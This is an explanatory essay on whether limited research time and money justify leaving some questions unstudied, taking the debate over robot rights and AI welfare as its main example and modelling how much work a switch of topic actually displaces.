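# Whether scarce research attention is a reason not to pursue some lines of inquiry

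## The question and the argument from scarcity

Research takes time, money and attention, so people who think one topic matters more than another sometimes conclude that researchers should leave the less important one alone, at least for now. They argue that the effort would do more good elsewhere, even if the work is accurate and well done. Funders make such comparisons when they choose between proposals, and researchers make them when they plan a year's work. In recent years, the best-known target of this argument has been research on robot rights, that is, on whether robots or other AI systems could or should have moral or legal rights.

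In *Work on Robot Rights Doesn't Conflict with Work on Human Rights* (2022), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes facing the complaint himself. He works mainly on theories of consciousness, and he sometimes writes and lectures on the moral status of possible future AI systems, meaning whether they could matter morally for their own sake. People occasionally ask him why he wastes time on hypothetical robots when the rights of real people are being disregarded today, and tell him to talk about those people instead. Some critics have made the point in print, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who called the debate "distracting and irresponsible", as The MIT Press Reader's *2020* reports. Some on the political left say much the same about rights for other non-humans, according to OpenGlobalRights' *The flawed case against more-than-human rights*.

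The objectors want Schwitzgebel to shift working time from robots to people's rights. Their objection applies whether he believes that no machine will ever have rights or that some soon will. Dropping the topic would not be enough if he used the time for something that did nothing for anyone's rights. The objection as he reports it leaves unclear how much of his time they want. It is compatible with his cutting back to a paper every few years, stopping until the situation of living people improves, or coming to regard the topic as one nobody should work on.

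Schwitzgebel grants that fighting for the rights of oppressed people is far more important, globally, than his own question, but he pursues it anyway. A reader who commented on the post objected that the work still allocates "certain scarce intellectual resources to a mythical being instead of real people", and that this is a value judgement which deserves debate.

### Working on a question and believing an answer

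A line of inquiry is a question or research programme on which people could spend sustained effort, and to pursue it is to work on it. For the philosopher Peter Achinstein, quoted in *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer 2025), pursuit includes stating a hypothesis precisely, applying it to new areas, drawing out its consequences and testing them. He does not include believing the hypothesis, or even thinking it probable. *Sins of Inquiry* (DiMarco and Khalifa 2021) defines a scientific pursuit as an allocation of resources with the aim of developing scientific tools and ideas.

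In economics, the opportunity cost of an effort is the value of what that effort would otherwise have produced. If a philosopher spends a month on robots and would otherwise have written a report on prison conditions, the opportunity cost of the month is the value of that report. If she would otherwise have written a paper about Kant's theory of space, the opportunity cost is the value of that paper, and her choice to work on robots leaves prisoners no worse off.

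Since pursuing a theory differs from believing it, the reasons for pursuit differ too. Fleisher (2022), in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*, illustrates this with a case from medicine. In 1980 the medical consensus was that excess stomach acid, often due to stress, caused peptic ulcers. Treatments based on the acid theory worked reasonably well, and a landmark 1954 study suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Around that time Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began to work on the idea that bacteria cause many ulcers, and this work eventually won them the Nobel Prize. Fleisher claims that, by the standards of good inquiry, they were rational to start when they did, although most of the evidence was then against the idea. Something other than evidence for the theory must have counted in favour of working on it.

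One such consideration is that researchers could test the theory. Most testable theories are false, so testability does little to make a theory probable, but a test teaches researchers something whatever the result. An anomaly, a fact that a theory explains badly, is a more striking case because it is evidence against the theory but also gives its supporters something definite to work on. Fleisher adds reasons that depend on what other people are doing. In his example, a sensible estimate in 1980 would have given the bacterial theory a 15 per cent chance of being true, but practically nobody was studying it. That neglect was mild evidence against the theory, since other scientists had presumably judged it unlikely, but it was also a good reason to pursue it.

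Fleisher calls all of these inquisitive reasons. An inquisitive reason favours an act because the act will probably help inquiry succeed, in a way that counts under the standards of inquiry. He adds the last condition to exclude cases like that of a scientist who gets slightly more done on afternoons when she has had a good sandwich. A sandwich shop next to one laboratory would help her research, but it is not an inquisitive reason to prefer the theory studied there.

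He then asks whether inquisitive reasons are epistemic, like evidence, or merely practical, like a salary. He argues that they are epistemic, partly through the example of an invented archaeologist named Archer, who cares about the weather but not about the truth. Archer can study a hypothesis that many others already study, in a pleasant climate, or a neglected one in a miserable climate. His own preferences favor the pleasant climate, but other people can still fault him as an inquirer for choosing it. The standard applies to him even though he doesn't care about the truth, just as evidence bears on what a person should believe even when she would rather not know.

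Philosophers disagree about which considerations should govern the choice of what to investigate. Richard Feldman treats it as a moral and prudential matter, in a passage that Willard-Kyle (2023) quotes and opposes in *The Knowledge Norm for Inquiry*. David Thorstad goes further, according to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, and holds that epistemic norms apply only to belief, while inquiry should be judged only by what is rational all things considered. Fischer (2025), in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, holds that both epistemic and pragmatic considerations govern the choice of experiments.

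Schwitzgebel's objectors can appeal to people in need whichever side of the dispute is right. If Feldman or Thorstad is right, such need is exactly the sort of reason that settles what to study. If Fleisher is right, work on robot rights could be excellent by the standards of inquiry, but he does not claim that those standards settle what one ought to do all things considered. He gives the comparison of a patient with a probably terminal illness whose optimism would improve her chances of survival. All things considered, she ought to expect recovery if she can, even though her evidence is against it. Similarly, a question can be a good one and still be the wrong one to spend the year on. Showing that the question of robot rights is interesting therefore does not answer the objection, nor does showing that the answer is probably no establish it.

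The ulcer case is also only partly comparable to the debate over robot rights. Marshall and Warren chose between two answers to one question, what causes ulcers, and everybody in the field wanted it answered. Robot rights and human rights are different questions, and the people who work on them may want different things. Fleisher's reasons help a field divide its labour among rival theories, but they don't help us compare the value of work on different questions, such as ulcer research and an excavation.

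### What is in short supply

Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher whose "economy of research" Duerr and Fischer take as their model, wrote that testing hypotheses is "so very costly in time, energy, and money". Critics who appeal to scarcity usually have more resources in mind than these three, and the resources are not all alike.

- Researchers' hours. Nobody can save them up, and one person's hours are a poor substitute for another's, since a roboticist cannot simply take over the work of a human-rights lawyer.
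- Grants. Money moves between topics far more easily than skill does, until a donor or a legislature ties it to a purpose. The total can also grow.
- Journal and conference space. A conference with forty slots has forty slots. An online journal can add articles almost without limit, though it will still run short of referees.
- Research participants. A patient with a rare disease who enrols in one drug trial often cannot join a second at the same time, and no budget increase will produce more patients.
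- Policymakers' time. A parliamentary committee has a fixed number of sitting days, and its members choose what to hear.
- Public attention. No committee allots it, and nobody knows its total. People may turn from one subject to another, or become interested in both together.

A resource is zero-sum when its total is fixed, so that one topic's gain is always another's loss. Conference slots on a given day are nearly zero-sum; public attention may or may not be. Schwitzgebel suspects that his objectors tacitly think of rights themselves as zero-sum, so that advocating for one group makes the others wait longer for theirs. Research hours and grants can be scarce whether or not rights are limited in this way.

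### The argument in four premises

Let X be the topic under attack and Y the topic that the critic prefers. The argument then runs:

1. Some resource that research on X uses is limited.
2. Work on X takes some of that resource from Y.
3. The resource would do more good if it went to Y.
4. If premises 1 to 3 are true, nobody should pursue X, at least for now.

It follows that nobody should pursue X, at least for now.

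The first premise is familiar in the philosophy of science. As University of Turku's *What Should We Do in Science?* (2022) explains, science needs resources, which limits how many research programmes people can start and sustain, so somebody has to choose. The second premise is that displacement occurs, meaning that work on one topic reduces the work or attention another receives. The third ranks the two uses of resources. These three premises, together with the modest assumption that doing more good counts in favour of a use, support the priority claim, which is that X deserves less effort than Y.

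The conclusion is stronger. It is the abstention claim that people should not pursue X at all for the time being, and only premise 4 supports it. Suppose the trustees of a foundation with a hundred grants accept premises 1 to 3 about robot rights and human rights, and give ninety-five grants to human rights and five to robot rights. They have respected the priority claim but violated the abstention claim. A critic may be right that the last five grants would also have done more good for human rights, but that is still a comparison. To show that the trustees did something wrong, the critic needs a rule, such as one requiring that each unit of a resource always go where it does the most good. Premise 4 depends on some rule of that kind.

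Philosophers call an idea pursuit-worthy when it deserves further work, whatever its present evidence. Duerr and Fischer distinguish two ways of asking whether an idea is pursuit-worthy. The absolute question is whether it is worth pursuing at all, given what it may yield and what it will require. The comparative question is which of several projects to choose when there aren't enough resources for all of them. A project can come last in the comparison and still be worth doing. Under a definition by Dunja Šešelja and colleagues, which University of Turku reproduces, it is rational for someone to pursue something if doing so is "sufficiently/most/etc." conducive to a set of goals. This wording leaves the same ambiguity, since "most" admits only the top-ranked options, while "sufficiently" may admit many more.

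The two claims differ little for a researcher who can take on only one project this year. If she ranks Y first, she has a plain reason not to take on X this year. But the abstention claim covers everyone who might work on X, including people who would never have worked on Y.

A critic could also try to argue for abstention without using human rights as the rival topic. Molinari (2026) argued in a conference talk that some science is worthless in a sense that differs from merely failing the usual tests of pursuit-worthiness. He identifies such science by its small research community, goals that hardly overlap with those of other scientists, and few achievable benefits outside the field. The critic would have to show that research on robot rights fits this description.

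In public debate, critics rarely spell out all four steps. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs a parallel complaint from newspapers, blogs and interviews, directed at talk of existential risk from AI, chiefly the risk of human extinction. This "Distraction Argument" begins with four supposed effects of such talk: hype and investment in AI increase, technology executives dominate policy discussion while advocating self-regulation, companies steer the discussion towards future risks, and politicians aim their proposals at possible future systems. The next premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today. The conclusion is that it does distract from those harms.

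That conclusion is roughly premise 2 of the argument from scarcity. In an interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell comes closer to premise 3 when she says that the focus on existential threats draws attention away from things "really important right now". Neither version includes the further claim that people should stop working on the subject.

### Other reasons to leave a question alone

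People object to research on many grounds. An objection rests on scarcity if it would no longer apply once researchers had all the hours, money and attention they could use. The following objections would still apply.

Some results are dangerous. Swoboda and colleagues describe a study by Urbina and colleagues, who showed that people could easily use an AI system built for designing medicines to design chemical weapons instead. The system could generate thousands of candidate agents, some potentially deadlier than known ones. More funding for such a search would strengthen the objection to it.

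In other cases the method wrongs the people in the study. Marshall drank a broth infected with bacteria to show that the bacteria cause stomach infections, which Fleisher treats as an act of courage in *Intellectual Courage and Inquisitive Reasons*. If Marshall had given the broth to patients without telling them, he would have wronged them, no matter how important it was to study ulcers or how much money he had. That would have been an objection to his experiment, and other researchers could still have studied the question ethically.

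A question may also presuppose something false, as when a detective asks who murdered a man who died of a heart attack. Willard-Kyle calls such a question defective because it has no true direct answer. Assigning more detectives to it would not help. The wording matters, because "Which rights do robots have?" presupposes that they have some, whereas "Could a robot have rights?" does not.

Critics of robot-rights research can shift from one of these grounds to another. In lecture slides, Gunkel (2019) distinguishes two things people may mean when they call the idea of robot rights unthinkable. They may mean that existing concepts leave no room for the idea, as when someone holds a theory of technology on which every machine is an instrument. Or they may mean that one should deliberately avoid the idea because it is a distraction, a waste of time or "fairy tale stuff". The first is close to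 a charge of confusion. The second combines the argument from scarcity with a doubt that there is anything to study. A convincing account of how a machine could hold a right would remove that doubt, but it would not answer the charge that the research is a distraction.

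## The case against research on robot rights

Several critics quoted in support of the distraction charge were writing about something other than research. *Robots Should Be Slaves*, by the AI researcher Bryson (2010), is mostly about artificial companions for the home. By "slaves" she meant servants that people own, on condition that nobody is dehumanised. She thought it would be wrong to let people believe that their robots are persons, partly because of what they would lose by believing it. For an individual, she counted the time and other resources he gives to the companion, what he gives up to do so, and whether he and everyone else affected end up better or worse off. Bryson allowed that this calculation of opportunity cost could favour the robot, since isolated old people are healthier with a dog and some lonely people may similarly gain from a machine.

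Her worry was that people have limited time and attention for social relationships and already spend much of it on television and computer games. She didn't extend this worry to scholars, and wrote that she was "not particularly concerned" that enthusiasm for robot citizens would attract government research money. She did worry that institutions would evade responsibility. If a train fails to stop at an unstaffed station, nobody is there to apologise or find the passengers a taxi, and she expected the same evasion on a larger scale once people blamed robots for what robots do.

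To turn this into a case against research on robot rights, a critic would have to show that the research encourages people to treat robots as persons. Bryson's own anecdote suggests that they need little encouragement. In the mid-1990s she worked on a humanoid robot that did not function at all, and well-educated colleagues told her, unprompted, that unplugging it would be unethical. She holds that builders must make robots to which their owners owe nothing, for instance by backing up a robot's memory elsewhere so that nobody hesitates between saving it and saving a person from a fire. To follow that rule, builders need some idea of what would give a machine a claim on its owner, so somebody has to study the question.

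On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament voted to recommend a legal framework under which some robots might count as "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause. In the editorial *Robots, Jobs, Taxes, and Responsibilities*, Floridi (2017) objected that lawyers have long known how to deal with such damage. Roman law held the owner of an enslaved person liable for what that person did, and the Romans understood that giving the enslaved person legal personality would relieve the owner of liability. Floridi then wondered whether electronic persons would own the data they generate, and whether somebody ought to liberate them. He said that speculating about such questions might be fun, but that it was "distracting and irresponsible" given the pressing issues at hand.

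Floridi appeals to scarcity when he uses the word "distracting", and he names some questions he thinks are more urgent, such as what happens to a bus driver who loses his job to a driverless bus, and who pays for his retraining when robots pay no taxes. But he offers no evidence that speculation about robots' rights had delayed work on either. His stronger argument, about liability, does not depend on scarcity, since it would apply equally to a parliament with unlimited time. He ends by asking for "less science fiction and more philosophy", so he is not asking philosophers to leave the subject.

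The legal scholar Ryan Calo put the question about resources more directly. After Saudi Arabia made a humanoid robot called Sophia a citizen in October 2017, Roland Benedikter argued in the online journal Cato Unbound that democracies should take this seriously. Calo understood him to want the United States and Europe to work out their own position on robot rights. Calo's reply in the same journal, *Much Ado about Robots*, recommends noting the "ugly irony" of the Saudi gesture and moving on. He doubts that existing law could absorb artificial people, and illustrates this with what he calls the Copy or Vote Paradox. An AI wakes up in America and claims the rights to procreate and to vote, which the law treats as basic. But it procreates by copying itself instantly, as often as it likes, and it wants a vote for every copy.

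Even if lawyers could solve such puzzles, Calo asks why anyone would "devote vast international resources" to them at this point in history. He thought AI was at least a century away from approximating all of human cognition, while robots were already killing people on the road and from the air, and algorithms were making more and more decisions about people's liberty. This is an argument from scarcity that applies only for now, and it is only as strong as his forecast. It is directed at large government programmes. A philosopher who spends a month on the question does not use vast international resources, and Calo's own paradox, which is a small contribution to the study of robot rights, takes up one paragraph. Benedikter answered in Cato Unbound's *A Gradual Way Forward* (2018) that democracies cannot ignore concrete proposals like the European one, although he was unsure whether such proposals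 merely anticipate an undesirable future or help to bring it about.

### Birhane and van Dijk's three arguments

In *Robot Rights?* (2020), the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk, who works on human-centred design, criticise the debate itself as "completely misguided". They argue from what robots are, from the harm the debate does, and from the attention it draws away from urgent problems. They don't separate these arguments, but each needs different support.

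Birhane and van Dijk argue that a robot is not the kind of thing to which anyone could grant or deny rights. They concede that if a human being is a very complicated physical system, engineers could in principle build another one, and there would be no reason to refuse it rights, but they reject the premise. Drawing on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, they hold that to be human is to live in a body, among other people and their practices, and that tools are part of this life but do not live it themselves. A blind person's cane, for example, becomes part of how that person perceives the street, but does not itself perceive anything. They think of robots in the same way. For the same reason, they reject Bryson's description of robots as slaves, since a slave is someone whom others have dehumanised, and a robot was never human.

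Birhane and van Dijk illustrate the point with Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people believed that they were hurting a man who was in fact an actor. Some participants were badly shaken, and one checked the death notices in the newspaper for fear that he had killed the man. The actor, however, had suffered no injustice. Birhane and van Dijk say that, similarly, a person who mistreats a lifelike robot may damage himself or coarsen society but does not wrong the robot. The comparison clarifies their view but does little to support it, because Milgram knew that his actor felt no pain, and the dispute is about whether some future machine might feel any.

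The objection that robots cannot hold rights does not depend on research attention being scarce. If it is correct, researchers would find no robot with rights even if they had unlimited time to look.

The harm argument does not depend on scarcity either, because a harmful debate would hurt more people if it were better funded. Birhane and van Dijk write that debating robots' supposed rights "contributes to real harm" to people who are already disadvantaged, and they suggest how it might. Advocates of robot rights often point out that societies once denied rights to slaves and women. Birhane and van Dijk reply that adding robots to that list demeans the people on it, because those people were wronged by being used as instruments, and a robot is an instrument. They also fear that talk of responsible machines lets the companies that build and sell them avoid responsibility.

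These are serious possibilities, but the evidence that follows concerns harm done with AI systems, and none of it traces any harm to a discussion of robot rights. The paper describes bias in systems that detect pedestrians of different skin tones, in predictive policing and in software that estimates whether an offender will reoffend. It also describes people who label images for very low pay to train machines, and others who do it for nothing whenever they pass one of Google's reCAPTCHA tests.

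Their best-known case has the same limitation. In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a street when a delivery robot made by Starship Technologies blocked the curb ramp, leaving her stuck in the road. Birhane and van Dijk say that asking whether such robots have a right to public space is "like protecting the gun instead of the victim". They may be right about whose interests should come first, but nobody in the story invoked the robot's rights. The student newspaper they cite reported that the University of Pittsburgh had paused its tests of the robots over safety concerns.

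The examples are much better evidence for the attention argument, but they support only half of it. They make it plausible that an hour spent on data labellers, or on wheelchair users and pavements, would do more good than an hour on hypothetical machines. The other half is the claim that debating the conditions for robot rights "keeps putting focus on (non-existent) machines". The closest thing to support for this is a contrast between Sophia, a robot with a famous face but rudimentary abilities, and the Roomba, a vacuum cleaner that uses a camera and sensors to map people's homes while they hardly notice it. But according to the paper, people overlook the Roomba because it fades into the background of daily life, which it would do even if no one had ever written about robot rights.

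Birhane and van Dijk put the attention argument to general readers in *A Misdirected Application Of AI Ethics*, where they say that people who claim to care about AI ethics should spend their "energy and time" on the welfare of vulnerable groups. They consider theorising about consciousness and agency "not a bad endeavor in and of itself", but they find it detestable to treat it as a pressing ethical issue. They want ethicists to begin with the lives of the people whom technology hurts most and work towards theory from there. This is an argument about priorities, so where they go further and reject the whole discussion, they have to rely on the other two arguments.

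If the argument about what robots are is sound, it is enough to show that the search for robots' rights is futile, and the attention argument about underpaid labellers is unnecessary. Similarly, nobody needs to mention hungry people to show that looking for the largest prime number is futile, because there isn't one. The comparison with human welfare matters only to readers who think that robots might have rights. For them, the value of further work depends partly on how likely that is. They can't settle that question without some of the philosophy that Birhane and van Dijk would like to put aside, though the two did a fair amount of it themselves to reach their own answer.

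### Corporate rights as the precedent

Four years later, Birhane and van Dijk explained how robot rights could cause harm in a paper with the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (2024). They argue that the right precedent for robot rights is corporate rights, which they say have mainly given capital more influence over politics and law at the expense of workers, consumers and voters. A company that could program its products to claim a right to be left alone by the state might escape regulation in the same way. They also cite American gun owners, who are often intensely attached to their weapons and whose rights, in their view, the Supreme Court has placed above public safety. They fear that attachment to machines could lead courts in the same direction.

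This objection is stronger than the one from 2020 because Birhane and colleagues explain who would benefit and how. But it is an objection to granting robots rights. To extend it to research, they have to claim that discussion makes legislation more likely, and they do, warning that a "premature and speculative" discourse could weaken existing accountability. That may be true in some cases, but scholars also discuss legal proposals in order to defeat them, as Birhane and colleagues do in the 2024 paper.

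The paper calls the idea of robot rights a "smoke screen", which is an objection to what the idea hides, though it is easily mistaken for one about scarce attention. If the image of the autonomous robot misleads people about the labour and energy that go into AI, it will do so however much time they have, and the remedy is a more accurate picture. The paper compares one use of time with another only when it says that a "far more urgent conversation" is waiting. It also proposes replacing the usual question with that of how granting or denying rights to a robotic system would affect the people who own, use, sell or are affected by it. Answering that question would also be research on robot rights, as most people would define it.

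### Schwitzgebel's reply and a reader's answer

In *Work on Robot Rights Doesn't Conflict with Work on Human Rights*, Schwitzgebel concedes that every word he says about robots is a word he is not saying about disabled people or oppressed ethnic groups. But the same is true of lecturing on fluoride chemistry, chatting about Wordle or taking a walk, and his critics don't object to those activities. So their objection cannot simply be that talking about robots takes time.

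Schwitzgebel is right that this would condemn nearly everything. But Birhane and van Dijk can answer that they are addressing people who profess a concern with AI ethics, and a chemist professes no such concern. Schwitzgebel anticipates a similar objection, that a philosopher who knows about rights is squandering that knowledge. He replies that he came to the subject from theories of consciousness, and that another contributor, Kate Darling, came to it as a roboticist interested in how people treat toy robots. Neither is an obvious recruit for human-rights work. Besides, an expert on human rights can write about something else for a while without neglecting them. Schwitzgebel was due to speak at a philosophy conference that month on the mistreatment of cognitively disabled people.

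The reply fits some researchers better than others. A specialist in consciousness may have little to offer a campaign against forced labour, but a lawyer who has spent years on corporate liability and now writes about electronic persons could switch back fairly easily. The complaint about wasted expertise therefore applies more strongly to her.

Schwitzgebel suspects that the objection treats rights as zero-sum, which would make speaking up for robots insulting. He thinks this is backward, because people who advocate for one group more often help other groups than oppose them, as Black and Jewish Americans did in the civil rights movement. He admits that this may apply less to robots, whose case is still remote. But he hopes that people who come to see that a being as different from us as a robot could deserve moral consideration may then think about other humans with a more open mind. His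 model is *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, in which recognising the rights of Data, an android, takes nothing from his human friend Geordi La Forge, who needs a visor to see.

Schwitzgebel hopes that thinking about androids will make people more generous to their neighbours, but he cites no evidence that it does. Some of his objectors fear instead that society will end up treating robots better than it treats disabled people or ethnic minorities. That fear resembles Bryson's worry about misplaced devotion. It concerns how people would distribute care once they believed in robots' rights, so it would apply even if research time were unlimited.

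The reader who raised the matter of "scarce intellectual resources" under the post, writing as Matti Meikäläinen, also argued that the help would run the other way. Inquiry into the rights of children, aliens or combatants might give philosophers a richer vocabulary, which they could apply to robots if the need ever arose. Discussions of robots, the reader argued, have to assume so much about the machines that their results are about as useful as a solved crossword. Work on either subject could help with the other. If the human cases would help more with robots than the reverse, that is a reason to study them first as long as it is safe to wait, because the later work on robots would be quicker and better.

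Another reader, signing as chinaphil, was irritated by writers who treat human rights as agreed and respected everywhere before extending them to machines. This reader asked only for a sentence at the start saying that the author was making a simplifying assumption. The complaint is about carelessness, not the use of research time.

### Gunkel's defence of asking

Gunkel defends asking about robot rights without predicting the answer. Birhane and van Dijk acknowledge that he does not rely on imaginary sentient machines, so their complaint about fantasy futures does not apply to him. In The MIT Press Reader, he starts with the meaning of "rights", a word that the jurist Wesley Hohfeld said even experienced lawyers used loosely. Hohfeld divided rights into claims, powers, privileges and immunities. The owner of a toaster, for example, has a privilege to use it and a claim against other people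 who might take it. Somebody could hold one of these without the others, and Gunkel thinks critics and journalists are wrong to assume that "robot rights" means the whole set of human rights.

His example is a proposal by the French lawyers Alain and Jérémy Bensoussan that social robots in the home should have a right to privacy, to protect the family's data. Calo's paradox about copies and ballots does not arise here, because this right would not give a device a vote. The right would also seem to restrain companies rather than excuse them. A critic could fairly ask why the law shouldn't give the right to the family instead, but that is a question about legal design, and someone has to work on the proposal to answer it.

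Gunkel says he doesn't know whether robots should have rights. He thinks people must engage with the question because how they think about it will have lasting consequences, and he points to the European resolution, which more than 250 scientists, engineers and other professionals opposed in an open letter. He says both sides take for granted that everything is either a person or property, and he wants to examine that assumption.

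The European episode shows that the question was no longer purely academic, and that even opponents of legal personality needed a considered view of it. But this only partly answers the argument from scarcity. It supports having some people who know the subject, but Gunkel does not say how many, or what they should give up to study it.

### From robot rights to AI welfare

More recently the argument has shifted towards the welfare of AI systems, meaning whether things can go well or badly for them in a way that matters morally. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Butlin, Harding et al., 2024) made the academic case for studying it. The paper argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or "robustly agentic", and that either property might be enough to make a system matter for its own sake. It doesn't claim that any system has either property yet.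 Because so much is uncertain, it recommends that companies acknowledge the issue, assess their systems for signs of these properties, and prepare policies in case they find some. The assessment methods it suggests borrow from research on animals, where scientists look for markers of experience because they cannot observe it directly.

Some people inside the laboratories had begun to say similar things. Long and colleagues quote Sam Bowman, who leads safety research at Anthropic, arguing in a personal capacity that the company should "lay the groundwork for AI welfare commitments". They also mention that Google had advertised for a scientist to work on machine cognition and consciousness. They say companies had done little or nothing about the subject for most of the preceding decade.

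Their report partly answers Bryson, who feared that people would waste time and money on machines that don't need it. Long and colleagues count this as one of two mistakes that research might prevent, the other being to harm systems that do matter. If millions of users are going to form opinions about their chatbots anyway, a reliable way of showing that a system feels nothing could prevent much misdirected care. Long and colleagues argue that the topic deserves some effort, but they don't compare AI welfare with other causes or say what should receive less, and they leave its bearing on AI safety and other issues for later work.

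In *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming* (August 2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, calls the study of "model welfare" "both premature, and frankly dangerous". He predicts that within two or three years developers will be able to build systems that convincingly imitate consciousness. Such systems would need fluent language, a long memory, an apparent personality, goals and some freedom to act on them, and he thinks existing techniques can supply nearly all of this. He expects many users to believe these systems are conscious and to campaign for AI rights.

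His essay argues partly from scarcity. He calls the debate over whether AI is actually conscious "for now at least, a distraction", and he wants people to "focus all our energy" on humans, animals and the natural environment. But most of the dangers he lists would remain even with more funding. He expects welfare research to feed delusions, deepen people's dependence on chatbots, and add another bitter division to politics already full of arguments about identity. If he is right, these dangers are a much better reason for caution than the time a few philosophers spend on the subject.

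Whether Suleyman is right depends on how the research affects public belief. He writes that it will be hard to rebut claims that an AI is suffering, because the science of detecting consciousness in machines is in its infancy. He takes this as a reason not to fund the science, though someone could draw the opposite conclusion. He thinks that anyone drawn into a long discussion of machine consciousness has probably already lost the argument, and presumably also that the discussion makes the idea look respectable. He gives no evidence for this. He cites neuroscientist Anil Seth's remark that simulating a storm doesn't make it rain inside the computer, but Long and colleagues' report quotes Seth as saying that it is "unwise to dismiss the possibility altogether".

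Suleyman does not want the whole area neglected, either. He wants companies to agree on what they may say about their systems, and engineers to build in moments that remind users they are talking to a machine, perhaps as a legal requirement. That would take much time and expertise. He would rather experts study why machines seem conscious than whether they are.

The older worry about accountability persists. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) warns that the rich have already used corporate personhood to gain privileges and avoid answering for misdeeds, and that technology investors now want to extend personhood to robots. The danger is in what legislatures and courts might do, and a legal scholar who spent a year studying robot rights and then argued against them would be helping to prevent it.

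## What researchers would do instead

The second premise of the argument from scarcity is that work on X takes time or money from Y. Critics usually support it by pointing out that people who study robot rights could study human rights instead. But whether their work takes time or money from human rights research depends on what they would do if they stopped.

Let v_X be the value of an hour of a researcher's work on X, and v_Y the value of an hour of her work on Y, on whatever scale the critic prefers. Let Z be everything else she might do, worth v_Z an hour on average. If she gave up X, some share d of the freed hours would go to Y and the rest to Z. Her work on X is worse than its replacement only if

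v_X < d·v_Y + (1 − d)·v_Z

Critics who compare X directly with Y are assuming that d is 1, so that every freed hour goes to the urgent topic.

Suppose, for illustration, that an hour is worth 1 on X, 5 on Y and 0.5 on Z. If a share d of the hours freed from X goes to Y and the rest goes to Z, a freed hour is worth 0.5 + 4.5d on average. This exceeds 1 only when d is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. Below that, the researcher does more good by staying with X, even though an hour on Y is worth five times as much.

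Eleven per cent is a fairly low threshold, and a critic can argue for a lower one. If an hour on Y is worth 50, d need only exceed about 1 per cent. The threshold also falls as Z gets closer in value to X. When the two are equal, it is zero, because the researcher loses nothing by swapping X for Z and any hour that goes to Y is a gain. This matters for philosophers, since it would be hard to show that a paper on robot rights is worth twice as much as one on animal minds. Someone who says she would otherwise have written a different philosophy paper has shown that her choice takes very little research time away from human rights, but she still needs a reason to think the robot paper is the better of the two.

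The required d can also be higher, because v_Y is the value of this researcher's own work on Y, which may be much lower than an expert's. If she would spend half her hours on Y learning the subject, v_Y falls from 5 to 2.5 and she needs a d of 25 per cent. If she has so little talent for Y that her hours on it are worth less than 1, she should not switch at all.

### Three researchers

A theorist of consciousness who stops writing about robots will probably write about octopuses or anaesthesia instead, because her expertise did not come from human-rights work. Schwitzgebel said the same of his own expertise. If 2 per cent of her freed time went to human rights, her average freed hour would be worth 0.59 under the first set of numbers, compared with 1 if she kept working on robots.

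A lawyer who litigates discrimination cases might start writing about electronic persons. If she would otherwise spend 60 per cent of that time on her cases, the average freed hour is worth 3.2, and the critic has a strong point. But this depends on when she writes. If her firm fixes her caseload and she writes at weekends, she might otherwise spend the time gardening, and d could be close to zero for her as well.

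A student choosing a first topic is harder to classify. She has little expertise to waste, and she may be seriously considering both human rights and robots. If d is 20 per cent, the average freed hour is worth 1.4, so she should probably drop robots. Her choice is also likely to affect more than a year's work, because people tend to stay near the topics they start with.

Changing field early has a downside, though apparently a modest one. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) examines applications to PhD programmes at a large research university. Applicants who made a pivot of average size, measured by the distance between their old discipline and the new one, had a 5.3 per cent lower probability of admission, or 0.8 percentage points against a baseline of 15 per cent. Among those who enrolled, the average pivot was associated with a 10.7 per cent lower rate of graduating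 at any given time. The change of field may not have caused either difference, and the paper suggests that a taste for novelty could make students both more likely to pivot and more likely to leave. In any case, penalties of this size hardly matter if an hour on Y is worth five times an hour on X. A philosophy student who picks prisons over robots for her thesis stays in her discipline and may face no penalty.

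### How far money moves scientists

The values of d above are guesses. The best evidence on how readily researchers change direction comes from biomedicine. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used records from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of biomedical research, to estimate how much funding it takes to move a scientist to a different topic. The NIH mostly supports projects that scientists think up themselves, but it also issues targeted calls, each setting aside money for a fairly narrow subject such as brain tumours in children.

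For each scientist and each call, Myers measured how similar the scientist's earlier papers were to the call's aims. His software scored two documents as more alike when they shared terms that are rare elsewhere. Of about 20.2 million pairings of a scientist with a call, only about one in 1,800 led to an application. He then estimated how much the chance of applying rose with the money on offer and with similarity, allowing for the number of rivals a scientist could expect. Comparing the two effects gives an estimate of how much extra money it would take to get scientists to change direction by a given amount.

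To move one standard deviation further from earlier work, a scientist would want about four times as much expected NIH funding. A standard deviation is a common measure of how widely values spread around their average, and here it is a fairly short distance. Myers illustrates it with a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. He picks three possible next projects, spaced one standard deviation apart and all within virology: a dengue vaccine trial in the same species, a DNA vaccine against a monkey virus related to HIV, and a new method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses.

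Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reprinted the abstract of an earlier draft, which put the price of such a move at an extra $1 million a year. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019), a summary for general readers, estimated that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million to change 30 per cent of their work, more than the NIH awards under any of its common grants. The similarity between a call and a scientist's earlier work also had much more influence than money on who applied. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1 per cent for similarity to a call had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

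Myers also compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their publications were closer to the aims of the call, but both effects had faded after four or five years.

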